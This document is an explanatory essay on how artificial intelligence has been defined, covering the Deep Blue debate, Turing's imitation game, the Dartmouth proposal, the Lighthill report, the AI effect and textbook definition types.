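# Defining artificial intelligence: human and rational standards, and what surveys of definitions show

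## What a definition of artificial intelligence is for

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the name of both a field of research that took shape in the 1950s and the programs and machines it has produced. Most accounts of AI involve getting machines to do what takes intelligence in people, but they differ on the details. Some authors judge machines against human beings, and others against a standard of correct reasoning or successful action. Legislators have written their own definitions because they had to settle which products a statute covers. None of these definitions is generally accepted. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) notes that people still apply the term to unrelated technologies and have no precise definition of it.

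### The case of Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. One of the frequently asked questions on IBM's website about the match was whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. In *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, McCarty (1997) shared IBM's reply with a scholarly mailing list: "The short answer is 'no.'" IBM explained that earlier designs that tried to mimic human thinking had not been very good at it, and that no formula exists for intuition.

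Richard Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, argued that IBM was wrong to say it did not. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, mainly using a minimax search. This kind of search plays out possible sequences of moves, scores the resulting positions with a rough formula, and then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Alpha-beta pruning lets it skip lines of play that cannot change the choice. Korf accepted that the machine worked this way and that no human plays chess like this, but argued that AI had always been much broader than simulating human thought. Korf thought this technique deserved to be called AI as much as any other, because chess was one of the field's original problems and AI researchers of the 1950s had added the scoring formula and the pruning to an older idea from game theory.

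The computer scientist Drew McDermott offered a third opinion in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). He agreed that the machine was not really intelligent but thought the usual argument for saying so, that it searched "blindly", was faulty. He answered that any real explanation of intelligence must end in small steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the firing of a single brain cell. Denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess because of how it does it is like denying that an airplane flies because it does not flap its wings. Deep Blue lacked breadth. It could win a game, but it could not recognize a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

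All three parties gave much the same account of what the machine did, so a complete log of its calculations would not have settled their disagreement. IBM's standard was resemblance to human thought, Korf's was the techniques and problems of a research tradition, and McDermott's was breadth. The name "AI" had acquired a bad reputation after years of broken promises, and Korf suspected that IBM, which treated the matches as marketing, therefore preferred to give some of the credit to "expert systems", a branch of AI with a better name. That may well explain why IBM chose its standard, but it does not show that the standard was mistaken.

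### Intelligence, AI systems and the field

People disagree about how to define AI partly because they confuse three things. Intelligence is a quality that people have, and that animals and perhaps machines have to some degree. An AI system is an artefact that somebody can build, sell or switch off. The European Union's AI Act defines AI in this sense, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break that definition into seven elements. Of these, the capacity to infer outputs from inputs does most to distinguish AI from ordinary software. AI as a field is an activity, with its own journals, problems and habits of work. AI100's *Defining AI*, part of a 2016 report by a Stanford University study panel, adopts a definition by Nils Nilsson that distinguishes the activity from the quality: AI is the work of making machines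 intelligent, and intelligence is whatever enables a thing to function appropriately and with foresight in its environment. In practice the term is used even more loosely, and *AI as IA* (2025) lists as one of its main meanings a set of methods that the research program draws on, such as machine learning, search and logic programming.

Korf and McDermott no longer contradict each other once the field of AI is distinguished from the quality of intelligence. Korf was asking whether Deep Blue came out of the field and used its methods, and McDermott was asking how intelligent it was. A product of AI research can have very little intelligence. There are also devices with some intelligence that are not much like AI products. The Stanford panel places a pocket calculator on the same spectrum of intelligence as the human brain, but remarks that such simple devices bear little resemblance to today's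 AI.

Even careful authors mix up the senses of "AI". In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) consider the definition in the leading textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which says that AI is the study and construction of agents that do the right thing. They object that a toaster does the right thing when it toasts bread properly. This treats the definition as one of AI systems, but Russell and Norvig were defining a field. A weaker form of the objection still holds, because the definition, read literally, would make toaster design a branch of AI research. Avoiding that result requires saying more about what an agent is, or about how difficult the right thing has to be.

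### Dictionary definitions and working definitions

Whether a definition can be wrong, and how to check, depends on its purpose. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang (2019) notes that a definition influences the research that follows it, and distinguishes two kinds. A dictionary definition describes how people use a word, while a working definition proposes how they should use it. In AI, a working definition usually serves to give a research project its goal. Surveys and counts of usage can refute a dictionary definition but not a working one, because its author may have departed from common usage on purpose, as the founders of new theories often do.

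Wang thinks the dictionary definition of AI is fairly clear: AI is what AI researchers have been doing. A journal reviewer can use that definition to decide whether a submission falls within the journal's scope, and Korf uses a very similar one to defend Deep Blue. But it would be useless as a project's goal. AI researchers have worked on theorem proving, speech, vision and robots, using methods with quite different theoretical foundations, and a team that aimed at all of it would have no basis for choosing one design over another.

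Wang also holds that researchers who dismiss defining AI as a waste of time still have a working definition, which shows in the goals they pursue and the tests they accept. This fairly describes how research goes, but the claim is nearly impossible to refute, since any choice a researcher made would reveal a definition. A statutory definition also prescribes a usage, but a legislature imposes it, whereas a researcher can only offer a working definition for others to try.

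### Carnap's four requirements

If common usage cannot decide between working definitions, something else has to. An influential proposal came from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in a 1950 book on the foundations of probability. Carnap described a procedure called explication, in which one replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one for some purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, sets out four things that Carnap wanted from the replacement:

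- similarity to the old concept, in the sense that it preserves the uses one cared about, even if the two do not cover exactly the same things;
- exactness, which meant a place in some clear and precise language, where possible a logical or mathematical one;
- fruitfulness, so that people can state laws with the new concept or connect it with theories that already work;
- simplicity, which comes last and decides between candidates that satisfy the other three.

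Each of these is a matter of degree, and they can conflict. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales. Biologists found a concept that excluded whales more useful, so they gave up some similarity to the everyday concept in exchange for fruitfulness, which Carnap cites as an acceptable trade-off. Definitions of AI involve similar trade-offs. A regulator might define AI by a closed list of techniques. This would make the definition more exact, because any official could check a product against the list, but it would start to diverge from what people mean by AI as soon as engineers invented a technique that was not on the list.

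Carnap's treatment of the word "confirm" shows how exactness can help. Scientists often say that some evidence confirms a hypothesis. Suppose P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis H before the evidence, and P(H | E) is its probability given the evidence E. The evidence confirms H *absolutely* if P(H | E) is above some fixed threshold, say 0.9. It confirms H *incrementally* if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 confirms it only incrementally, while evidence that lowers it from 0.97 to 0.93 confirms it only absolutely. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap argued that some of these assumptions concern absolute confirmation and others incremental confirmation, so nobody should have combined them. "Is Deep Blue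 AI?" went wrong in a similar way, because "AI" was used for both a quality and a family of methods.

Peter Strawson, another philosopher, objected that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that the original problem often comes from vague wording and disappears once someone states it precisely. Strawson's objection has some force for AI, because a machine might satisfy a working definition of intelligence and still lack what people were wondering about when they asked whether a machine could be intelligent. The requirement of similarity offers some protection, but how much similarity is enough depends on the purpose. In Carnap's view, a concept can have several explications, none of which is the correct one.

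Wang adopts the four requirements to judge definitions of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) takes a similar approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad rather than task-specific ability. It examines what requirements a concept of AGI would have to meet to serve its purpose, rather than what the term "really" means.

### Two questions that divide definitions

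Most proposed definitions differ in how they answer two questions: whether the standard is human or rational, and whether it applies to thought or to behaviour. A human standard compares a machine with what people do, mistakes included, while a rational standard compares it with an ideal of correct reasoning or successful action. The answers combine to give the four types in Russell and Norvig's textbook. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) point out in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* that a machine might do the same thing as a person for quite different reasons, such as following hard-wired rules, and would then meet a human standard of behaviour but not of thought. The idea of an agent, a system that receives inputs from an environment and acts on it, helps make the second question precise. Wang describes an agent by three sequences, its percepts P, its internal states S and its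 actions A. A definition in terms of thought places conditions on S, and one in terms of behaviour uses only P and A. IBM held Deep Blue to a human standard of thought, but Deep Blue does very well by a rational standard of behaviour with winning at chess as the goal.

### Whether anyone needs a definition

Wang argues that a project needs a definition of AI because technical skill cannot fix a system whose design decisions rest on incompatible ideas of what AI is. For example, a program meant to do arithmetic as people do must make human mistakes, which a program meant to give correct answers must avoid. A team that wants both without noticing the conflict will make incompatible design decisions. Different definitions also make it harder to evaluate systems across projects. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and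 they have little reason to accept benchmarks based on a definition they reject. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that the coherence of the whole field depends on a clear notion of intelligence. That is harder to accept, given how much the field has achieved without one.

The need for a definition is clearer in law, because the AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition. In its guidelines, the European Commission puts a chess program that uses minimax search with a heuristic evaluation function under the heading of systems outside the Act's scope, because such programs apply predefined rules and do not learn from data. Korf thought this technique deserved the name AI if anything did. The Commission's line is also not sharp, since earlier in the same guidelines it lists search methods among the techniques that can make a system AI,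 and it warns readers not to apply the definition mechanically. The distinction matters little for a chess program, because the Act places no requirements on the great majority of AI systems, but it could determine whether the maker of software that ranks job applicants has any duties under the Act.

The Stanford panel, however, wrote that the lack of a definition "probably has helped the field to grow", because researchers could proceed with only a rough sense of direction. (Krafft and colleagues credit the remark to Philip Agre, but it is the panel's.) The panel offered no evidence for this, and evidence would be hard to find because nobody can observe how the field would have developed with a definition. The panel immediately added that a definition remains important.

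Other considerations support the panel. Physics, chemistry and biology acquired their boundaries gradually, as Wang concedes, and researchers in those fields began work without a definition. An early definition can also be too narrow. Sloman (1989), in *Is there a definition of AI?*, complained that most people who try to define AI are ignorant of its breadth and know nothing, for instance, of the work on vision, speech or robotics. And researchers can sort many cases without a definition. When Krafft and colleagues asked 98 AI researchers whether particular technologies were AI, 93% agreed that Apple's voice assistant Siri was, and none thought binoculars were. But they split on the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60% called AI, and a definition is useful for harder cases like this.

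Agre took a doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory before turning to social science. *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (Agre, 1997) describes how AI researchers used words such as "planning". The word had an exact technical meaning inside a program, but researchers could also use it to describe almost any purposeful behaviour, which let them carry a method from story-telling to design to medical diagnosis. Agre thought this looseness also did serious harm. Because the word could cover everything, his colleagues could hardly make sense of the suggestion that people do not conduct their lives by means of plans, and so they found it very hard to imagine other approaches. This is one former insider's testimony, and it concerns the field's working vocabulary rather than the name "AI", but it suggests that vagueness can help a field spread while holding back its thinking.

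Wood and colleagues prefer to avoid the term "AI" wherever possible. They point out that in military use alone, it covers both vision software that identifies tanks in sensor feeds and language models that draft briefings. (A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one.) An objection to one may not apply to the other, so they want critics and regulators to name the specific system they mean. Even so, they first had to adopt a working definition of AI to make clear which systems their article covered.

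## The historical record: what researchers have counted as AI since 1950

The argument over Deep Blue continued a debate that began before the field had a name. The founders of AI disagreed about what they were trying to build, and later writers have often treated their statements as firmer definitions than they were.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" He thought it absurd to answer by looking at how people use the words, because that would leave the answer to a Gallup poll, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often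 if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, which is closer to the best-known version, in which the interrogator has to tell a person from a machine.

The typed messages keep appearance and voice out of the contest, so that only intellectual abilities count. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer given after about thirty seconds is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error, but it suits a game that judges behaviour by a human standard, since a machine that has to pass for a person must not be too good at arithmetic.

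Turing saw that such a standard might be unfair to machines. Slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine, and a machine might likewise think in its own way and fail to pass for a man. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and did not try to refute it, answering only that it need not trouble us if somebody builds a machine that plays the game well. The answer makes sense if success in the game is a sufficient sign of thinking but not a necessary one. If success were necessary, the test would wrongly reject any machine that thought in an unhuman way. Turing added later that his criterion would be unsatisfactory only if computers turned out to play badly. John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, read the test in the same way. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) calls it "one-sided", because a machine could be intelligent without knowing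 enough about people to imitate one.

Whether fooling a judge is a sufficient sign of intelligence depends on the judge. McCarthy wrote of a machine that could fool a "knowledgeable" observer, and warned that some people readily believe a rather dumb program to be intelligent. Turing's forecast was about an average interrogator. He predicted that in about fifty years, such a person would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions, compared with 50% by guessing. He did not call this figure a pass mark when he stated it.

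Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He considered the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He did not define thinking, and he would not let common usage settle the question, though he expected usage to shift in his favor.

He also explained why the machine in the game should be a digital computer. Many machines move between a finite number of distinct states, and a table can list which state follows from each state and input. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can use this table to work out what the machine would do, and so mimic it. One suitable computer can therefore stand in for all such machines, and the remaining task is to find the right program.

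### The Dartmouth proposal and the choice of a name

The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which requested funding for ten men to work together for two months. The proposers were John McCarthy, who taught mathematics at Dartmouth College; Marvin Minsky, a research fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory. They based the study on the conjecture that learning and every other feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate them.

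The conjecture does not define intelligence. It assumes that intelligence has features and that precise descriptions of them exist to be found. The proposers named seven aspects of the problem:

- getting more out of existing computers through better programs;
- programming a computer to use a language;
- arranging artificial neurons so that they form concepts;
- measuring how efficient a calculation is;
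- self-improvement;
- forming abstractions from sensory and other data;
- the part that guided randomness plays in creativity.

Some of these concern the human mind, and others would belong in any theory of computing. One stated aim was to have machines solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". The word "now" makes the aim depend on the date, because a problem no longer qualifies once a machine can solve it.

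McCarthy later gave two reasons for the name, neither of which involved a theory of what intelligence is. While he and Shannon were collecting papers for an earlier volume, Shannon had insisted on a modest title, *Automata Studies*, and many of the papers that arrived struck McCarthy as pedestrian. McCarthy (1987) recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that for the summer project he "wanted to nail the flag to the mast". In *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of a collection of essays on the sociology of AI, he explained that he had also wanted to escape association with "cybernetics", the study of control and communication in animals and machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded. McCarthy thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

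Some of those who attended the Dartmouth workshop disliked the name "artificial intelligence", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who with Cliff Shaw had written a program that proved theorems in elementary logic, went on calling their work "complex information processing" for some years. That name described what their programs did and left open whether the result was intelligent. At Dartmouth, only they and Arthur Samuel, whose program learned to play checkers, had results from working programs. McCarthy, who was not a neutral judge, maintained that the field eventually saw the value of putting its long-term goal in its name, and that the organizations that resisted longest contributed little. By his own account, the summer produced no real joint work, and those already working on AI mostly carried on as before.

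### What the founders later said they meant

Thirty years on, the founders still described the goal differently. Wang compares three of their statements. In 1976, Newell and Simon wrote of "general intelligent action", by which they meant the range of intelligence seen in human action. In any real situation, the system's behaviour would suit its own ends and adapt to the demands of the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. Minsky wrote in 1985 that intelligence usually means the ability to solve hard problems. In 1988, McCarthy described AI as concerned with methods of achieving goals when the available information is complex in certain ways. He thought the methods depended on the problem and would be much the same for a human, a Martian or a computer program.

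Whether Deep Blue counts as AI depends on which of these definitions is used. It fails Newell and Simon's test because it could act appropriately only in a chess game. It passes Minsky's if chess is a hard problem, but how hard a problem is depends on who or what is solving it. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator, and a problem that was hard for every machine in 1957 may be easy for a cheap one forty years later. On McCarthy's account, the result depends on Deep Blue's methods, which he thought poorly of.

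McCarthy later shortened his account to one sentence, which defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. The word "computational" excludes strength, money and luck, which also help people achieve goals. He admitted that the definition was incomplete, and wrote that nobody could yet give a solid one without referring to human beings, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures deserve to be called intelligent. He also warned against applying human tests to computers. A child's ability to repeat a long string of digits correlates with other intellectual abilities, but even a very limited computer can repeat one perfectly.

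None of these statements requires a machine to work as the human brain does, although Newell and Simon take the breadth of human action as their measure. But the field also had a psychological side, to which Newell and Simon belonged. Jordan and Russell, in *Computational Intelligence*, distinguish an engineering discipline that builds intelligent machines from an empirical science that models human intelligence on computers, and call the two views complementary. In Britain in the early 1970s, a dispute over public funding centred on whether AI could be anything besides these two.

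### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council, which funded British university science, was receiving a growing number of applications for AI work and wanted an outsider's opinion. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work on fluids. The *Lighthill Report* (1973), based on two months of reading and correspondence, divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read handwriting, translate or assemble products. Category C was the use of computers to model the central nervous system. Category B was "building robots", by which he meant devices, including programs, that mimic human abilities without doing a useful job. Its main justification would be as a bridge for ideas between the other two.

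Lighthill found respectable though disappointing progress in A and C, and little in B. He singled out the combinatorial explosion as the general cause. A program with n choices at each of r steps has n^r paths to consider, so ten choices at each of eight steps give a hundred million paths. Programs coped only when their programmers supplied detailed human knowledge of the subject. Chess programs had reached the level of a good English county club player, and Lighthill credited even that to the people who had written the formula for scoring positions. Because B had not worked as a bridge between A and C, he saw no single field of AI. He predicted that over the next twenty-five years its parts would drift towards the subjects where people used them.

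The Council published replies in the same volume. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, with its own aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. An automatic landing system belongs to A, because it needs to follow a radio beam and does not need a pilot's intelligence. A model of the human mind belongs to C, because it has to reproduce human limits, such as a short-term memory that holds only about seven items. A researcher in B may ignore that limit, because it is an accident of the human brain and has little to do with intelligence as such.

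Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh research group, called the missing subject "intelligence theory" and compared robots to wind tunnels. Aerodynamics, rather than the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft design to the study of birds, and wind tunnels are where people test it. Michie conceded that the corresponding science for AI was still primitive. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, also at Edinburgh, thought AI's main scientific value lay in helping to explain how people think, and suggested the name "cognitive science". He mocked a Council panel for grouping several topics under "machine intelligence" on the grounds that none of them seemed to require the study of human thought, pointing out that analytical chemistry would also qualify by that test.

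Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, sided with Lighthill. He called AI "a rather pernicious label to attach to a very mixed bunch of activities" and thought the term too indefinite for a coherent policy. He thought a policy of rejecting everything called AI would penalize sound projects, while favouring all of it would waste money.

In a separate reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy argued that the three categories omitted the field's main scientific activity, the study of the structure of information and of problem solving, whatever the application and whether or not any animal worked that way. He wrote that chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors".

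The best argument against Lighthill's report is that he defined category B as work that was neither useful nor biological, then judged it by what it gave to useful and biological work. He had therefore ruled out treating intelligence as a subject in its own right before he looked at any results. His complaints about the results were harder to dismiss. McCarthy agreed that some researchers had been over-optimistic about general methods, and he criticized the field for "look ma, no hands" papers, which announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how. Sutherland found little first-class basic work in Britain. Michie, who had a laboratory to defend, rejected that verdict.

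According to an overview published with the online edition of Lighthill's report, the report caused a loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. The way it divided up the field affected people's jobs, although Lighthill had called the report no more than a highly personal view.

### The AI effect

Many AI researchers believe that people stop calling a task "AI" once machines can do it. This is known as the AI effect, and chess is the usual example. Schank and Riesbeck recall that early researchers chose chess and theorem proving because they were especially hard and so seemed to show intelligence. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, as Sweeney (2003) notes in *That's AI?*, and IBM then denied that its winning machine used AI at all.

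The people who withheld the word had different reasons, and not all of them were moving the goalposts. Some had learned something about the task. In reply to Lighthill, McCarthy predicted that master-level chess would take more than better ways of searching through moves, and that programs would need to recognize patterns and break a position into parts. He was wrong about this, because Deep Blue won mainly by search, but he did not change his standard. In 2007 he complained that chess programs substituted "large amounts of computation for understanding", and that the field had behaved like geneticists who gave up studying fruit flies in order to race them. He had always valued chess for what it might reveal about intellectual mechanisms, and had mistakenly expected that no program could win without them.

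Techniques can also stop being called AI once they become useful. Michie complained in the 1973 symposium that programmers had taken over search methods from AI without knowing where they came from. He also listed programming tools that had spread from AI laboratories to other users. Needham disputed this sort of claim in the same volume, arguing that several ideas AI researchers regarded as their own were older and had come from library automation, machine translation or ordinary programming. People may therefore disagree about whether a technique was ever AI, even if they agree that it no longer is.

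IBM's denial belongs to a third kind, in which an organization drops the term "AI" because of the term's reputation. IBM had turned against AI before, according to McCarthy. In 1959 Herbert Gelernter, working for IBM, produced a program that proved geometry theorems, which McCarthy considered the company's best AI work up to then. He recalls that IBM became hostile to AI that same year and stayed so until about 1983. Many researchers likewise identify more with a specialty such as vision or planning than with AI, and according to Wang they add or drop the "AI" label as its public image changes.

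The effect is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. People who refuse to call a program intelligent may be changing their standard, or they may have learned that the task needs less intelligence than they thought. One way to tell is to check whether they stated their standard before the machine succeeded. McCarthy did, while IBM gave its reasons afterward. Some definitions also make the effect inevitable. If intelligence is the ability to solve hard problems, and a problem stops counting as hard once a cheap machine can solve it, then a machine will stop counting as intelligent once cheap machines can solve the same problems.

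### Robots without models, and progress by benchmark

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against the assumption, shared by most of the founders, that an intelligent machine would hold a description of the world and reason about it before acting. Brooks and his colleagues built autonomous robots with little or no internal state. Sweeney lists the robots' typical behaviours as wandering, avoiding obstacles, following walls or people, delivering objects and cleaning floors. A robot can follow a wall without a map by using its sensors to keep correcting its steering.

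A definition in terms of thought would exclude such a robot, however well it gets around a room, because it has hardly any internal states to judge. The four-way division of definitions did not suit it well either, because it behaves more like an insect than like a person or an ideal reasoner. Sweeney had to add a class for animals to include this work. The Roomba, which the AI researchers surveyed by Krafft and colleagues disagreed about, comes from a company that Brooks helped to found.

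Meanwhile, funders were changing what counted as progress. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the change through interviews, archives and computational analysis. By their account, the US government gave AI researchers large grants with little supervision until the late 1980s, much as it did for basic science. Rival camps developed incompatible theories of how to make a machine think, and when their projects fell short of the early promises, funding shrank. The government then steered the field towards tasks of military and commercial interest, and measured progress with benchmarks, which scored programs on how accurately they predicted the right answers for a set of examples.

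Two researchers who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still agree on which program made fewer errors. Benchmarks let the field avoid the question of definition, and Koch and Peterson argue that its most dramatic progress came after this change and largely because of it. The drawback they describe is that the focus on accuracy displaced other scientific values, such as explanation and economy, and by the 2010s research had converged on a single approach, training ever-larger neural networks on ever more data. It is hard to say how much of the success came from benchmarks, since Koch and Peterson also credit large datasets and faster computers. But the history lends some support to the Stanford panel's suspicion that AI grew well without a definition, because shared scores served some of the purposes that a shared definition might have served.

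### "Artificial general intelligence"

Some researchers thought the field had given up its original aim. Sweeney cites Brooks's 1991 remark that AI researchers no longer talked about replicating the full power of human intelligence. Wang recounts how two presidents of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence reacted in opposite ways to the field's variety. In 1998 Randall Davis was happy to treat intelligence as a collective noun and AI as the study of many possible designs. In 2006 Ronald Brachman worried that the field had split into separate parts, and urged his colleagues to think about how to combine them in one system.

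Others wanted a separate name for the old aim. Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term to Ben Goertzel in the early 2000s, and Goertzel adopted it while editing a book on machines with broad abilities. It gave a scattered group of researchers a shared name for their work, much as McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence" had done in 1955.

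The objection to the new term, "general" AI, is that "AI" already had that meaning. The Dartmouth proposers wanted machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. McCarthy wrote in his 2007 article that AI aims at human-level intelligence, although many people in particular research areas were much less ambitious. Calling this aim "general" AI concedes that plain "AI" now means something narrower. The narrower meaning probably fit how most researchers spent their time, but McCarthy was still using "AI" in its original sense.

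### Katz on whom the label serves

In *Artificial Whiteness*, Yarden Katz (2020), a former AI researcher, argues that the vagueness of the label "AI" is "a feature, not a bug". According to Katz, AI took shape among American military funders, corporations and universities, and its promoters could keep reinventing it to suit these patrons because nobody could pin the term down. In the 1970s they presented the mind as a machine that processes symbols, and by around 1990 as something more like a statistical engine driven by sensory data. When social movements put racism and inequality on the agenda, a new set of experts in "critical AI" appeared and, in Katz's view, ended up serving the same interests. Katz compares this with whiteness, a category whose boundaries have also shifted while it went on serving those in power. On this account, AI is a "technology of whiteness", which serves white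 supremacy and resembles it in form, and exposing its incoherence would not make it collapse because it never depended on being coherent.

Parts of the record support this. McCarthy attributed the field's good fortune to ARPA, the US defence research agency. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had argued that the military was building large command systems without supporting the science behind them, and ARPA gave him an office and a budget to correct this. McCarthy added that the general scientific establishment had little or no say. Koch and Peterson also found that the government redirected AI towards military and commercial tasks.

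But vagueness did not always help the people who used the label. Needham used it as an argument against giving AI privileged funding, and British researchers suffered from Lighthill's doubts about the unity of their field. IBM, among the most powerful institutions in computing, twice distanced itself from the word when that was convenient. Katz could reply that a flexible label can survive such setbacks and still serve power in the long run. But the thesis would then fit almost any history, since it would count it as service to power when institutions adopt the label and as flexibility when they drop it.

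The vagueness also has a simpler explanation. The founders disagreed about intelligence from the start, and McCarthy picked a name that committed them to very little. The label could therefore be vague without anyone designing it that way, though this does not explain why it lasted, which is Katz's main interest. The comparison with whiteness is weaker still, because many terms have loose and shifting boundaries. Agre argued that the word "planning" spread through AI because it was loose, and he explained this without appealing to race or empire.

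McCarthy responded to a similar attack long before Katz's book, when a critic called the culture of AI "imperialist". He answered that whether a program can usefully assist a doctor or a credit-card authorizer is an objective question, which a study of the culture will not settle. That is true, and it limits what Katz can show, because the interests behind a claim do not make it false. But McCarthy's answer does not address Katz's question about who benefits.

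### Founders' statements as evidence

McCarthy is the main witness to how AI got its name, but his memory was not perfect. In 1987 he believed that Oliver Selfridge had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but Selfridge is not among its four authors. He warned readers that he was working from recollection and that the subject needed a historian. More importantly, he claimed in the review that the proposers had considered human behaviour only as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks. The proposal is less clear-cut. The proposers speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, and they wanted to know what separates creative thinking from merely competent thinking. Their conjecture is about simulating intelligence. McCarthy's account fits his own later views better than it fits the whole proposal.

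Documents from the period reflect the purposes they were written for. The Dartmouth proposal was a request for a grant. Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy, recalled that Turing intended the 1950 paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as propaganda to persuade people that computers were more than calculating engines. The paper is a poor guide to what anyone was building, though it may still contain good arguments.

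Turing's paper, though famous, may not have guided the AI researchers who came after it. Sweeney, following the computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes, writes that "artificial intelligence" at first referred only to Turing's dream of a machine that behaves like a human. But when McCarthy asked a panel of AI researchers in about 1979 which of them had read Turing's paper early in their work, none said they had. Either they had arrived at a similar aim on their own, or Turing's game described the aim less well than later writers assumed.

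Founders can say with some authority what they intended and why they chose a word, but they cannot speak for the thousands of people who later worked under it. To find out more directly what those people did, McCarthy proposed sorting doctoral theses and conference papers by approach and counting them. Sweeney later did something similar with the works cited in a leading textbook and found that hardly any described machines modelled on human beings.

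## Textbook definitions and the research they cite

Sweeney counted the works cited in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, by the kind of AI they described. She took her list of kinds from the same textbook. Russell and Norvig had collected definitions of AI from eight other textbooks and sorted them into four types, based on whether they used a human or rational standard and whether they applied it to thought or behaviour. Sweeney lists the eight books by year.

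| Book | Year | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman, *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* | 1978 | Thinking humanly |
| Haugeland, *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* | 1985 | Thinking humanly |
| Charniak and McDermott, *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* | 1985 | Thinking rationally |
| Kurzweil, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* | 1990 | Acting humanly |
| Schalkoff, *Artificial Intelligence: An Engineering Approach* | 1990 | Acting rationally |
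| Rich and Knight, *Artificial Intelligence* (2nd edition) | 1991 | Acting humanly |
| Winston, *Artificial Intelligence* (3rd edition) | 1992 | Thinking rationally |
| Luger and Stubblefield, *Artificial Intelligence* (2nd edition) | 1993 | Acting rationally |

Russell and Norvig chose the examples, and Sweeney did not know how many students had used each book, so the even spread does not show how popular each type was. The two oldest books define AI by a human standard and the two newest by a rational one, but Sweeney thought eight books were too few to establish a shift. In their second edition (2003), Russell and Norvig replaced both definitions under "acting rationally" with newer ones, by David Poole and colleagues and by Nils Nilsson.

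Some textbook definitions are hard to place in Russell and Norvig's categories. Charniak and McDermott define AI as the study of mental faculties through computational models, which a psychologist interested in human mistakes could accept. Winston's definition covers perceiving and acting as well as reasoning, yet Russell and Norvig classed it under thought. The two definitions under acting humanly are even harder to place. Kurzweil wrote of machines that perform functions for which people need intelligence, and Rich and Knight of making computers do things that people currently do better. Both use people to choose the tasks but set no human standard of success, since the machine need not do the tasks in a human way. Chess fit both definitions until Deep Blue won, and Deep Blue did not have to play like a person to qualify.

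The division is also not the only one available, and Wang prefers a sorting into five types.

### What counts as success

A machine succeeds at acting humanly if it passes for a person, as in Turing's imitation game. According to Russell and Norvig, a computer would need four abilities to pass: using a human language, storing what it knows, reasoning from what it has stored, and learning. A "total" Turing test, in which the judge can also show the machine things and hand it objects, also requires perception and robotics. These six subjects make up most of AI, yet few researchers have tried to pass the test. Russell and Norvig think the researchers were right, and compare them to aeronautical engineers, who do not try to build machines that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons.

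Under the "thinking humanly" definition, a program's internal steps have to match a person's. Researchers therefore need a theory of how people think, which they can get from introspection, psychological experiments or brain imaging. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver (1961) broke a goal into smaller goals and chose the next one by comparing the current situation with the desired one. Newell and Simon wanted more than a solution, so they compared the order and timing of the program's steps with those of people working on the same problems. This kind of work now belongs largely to cognitive science.

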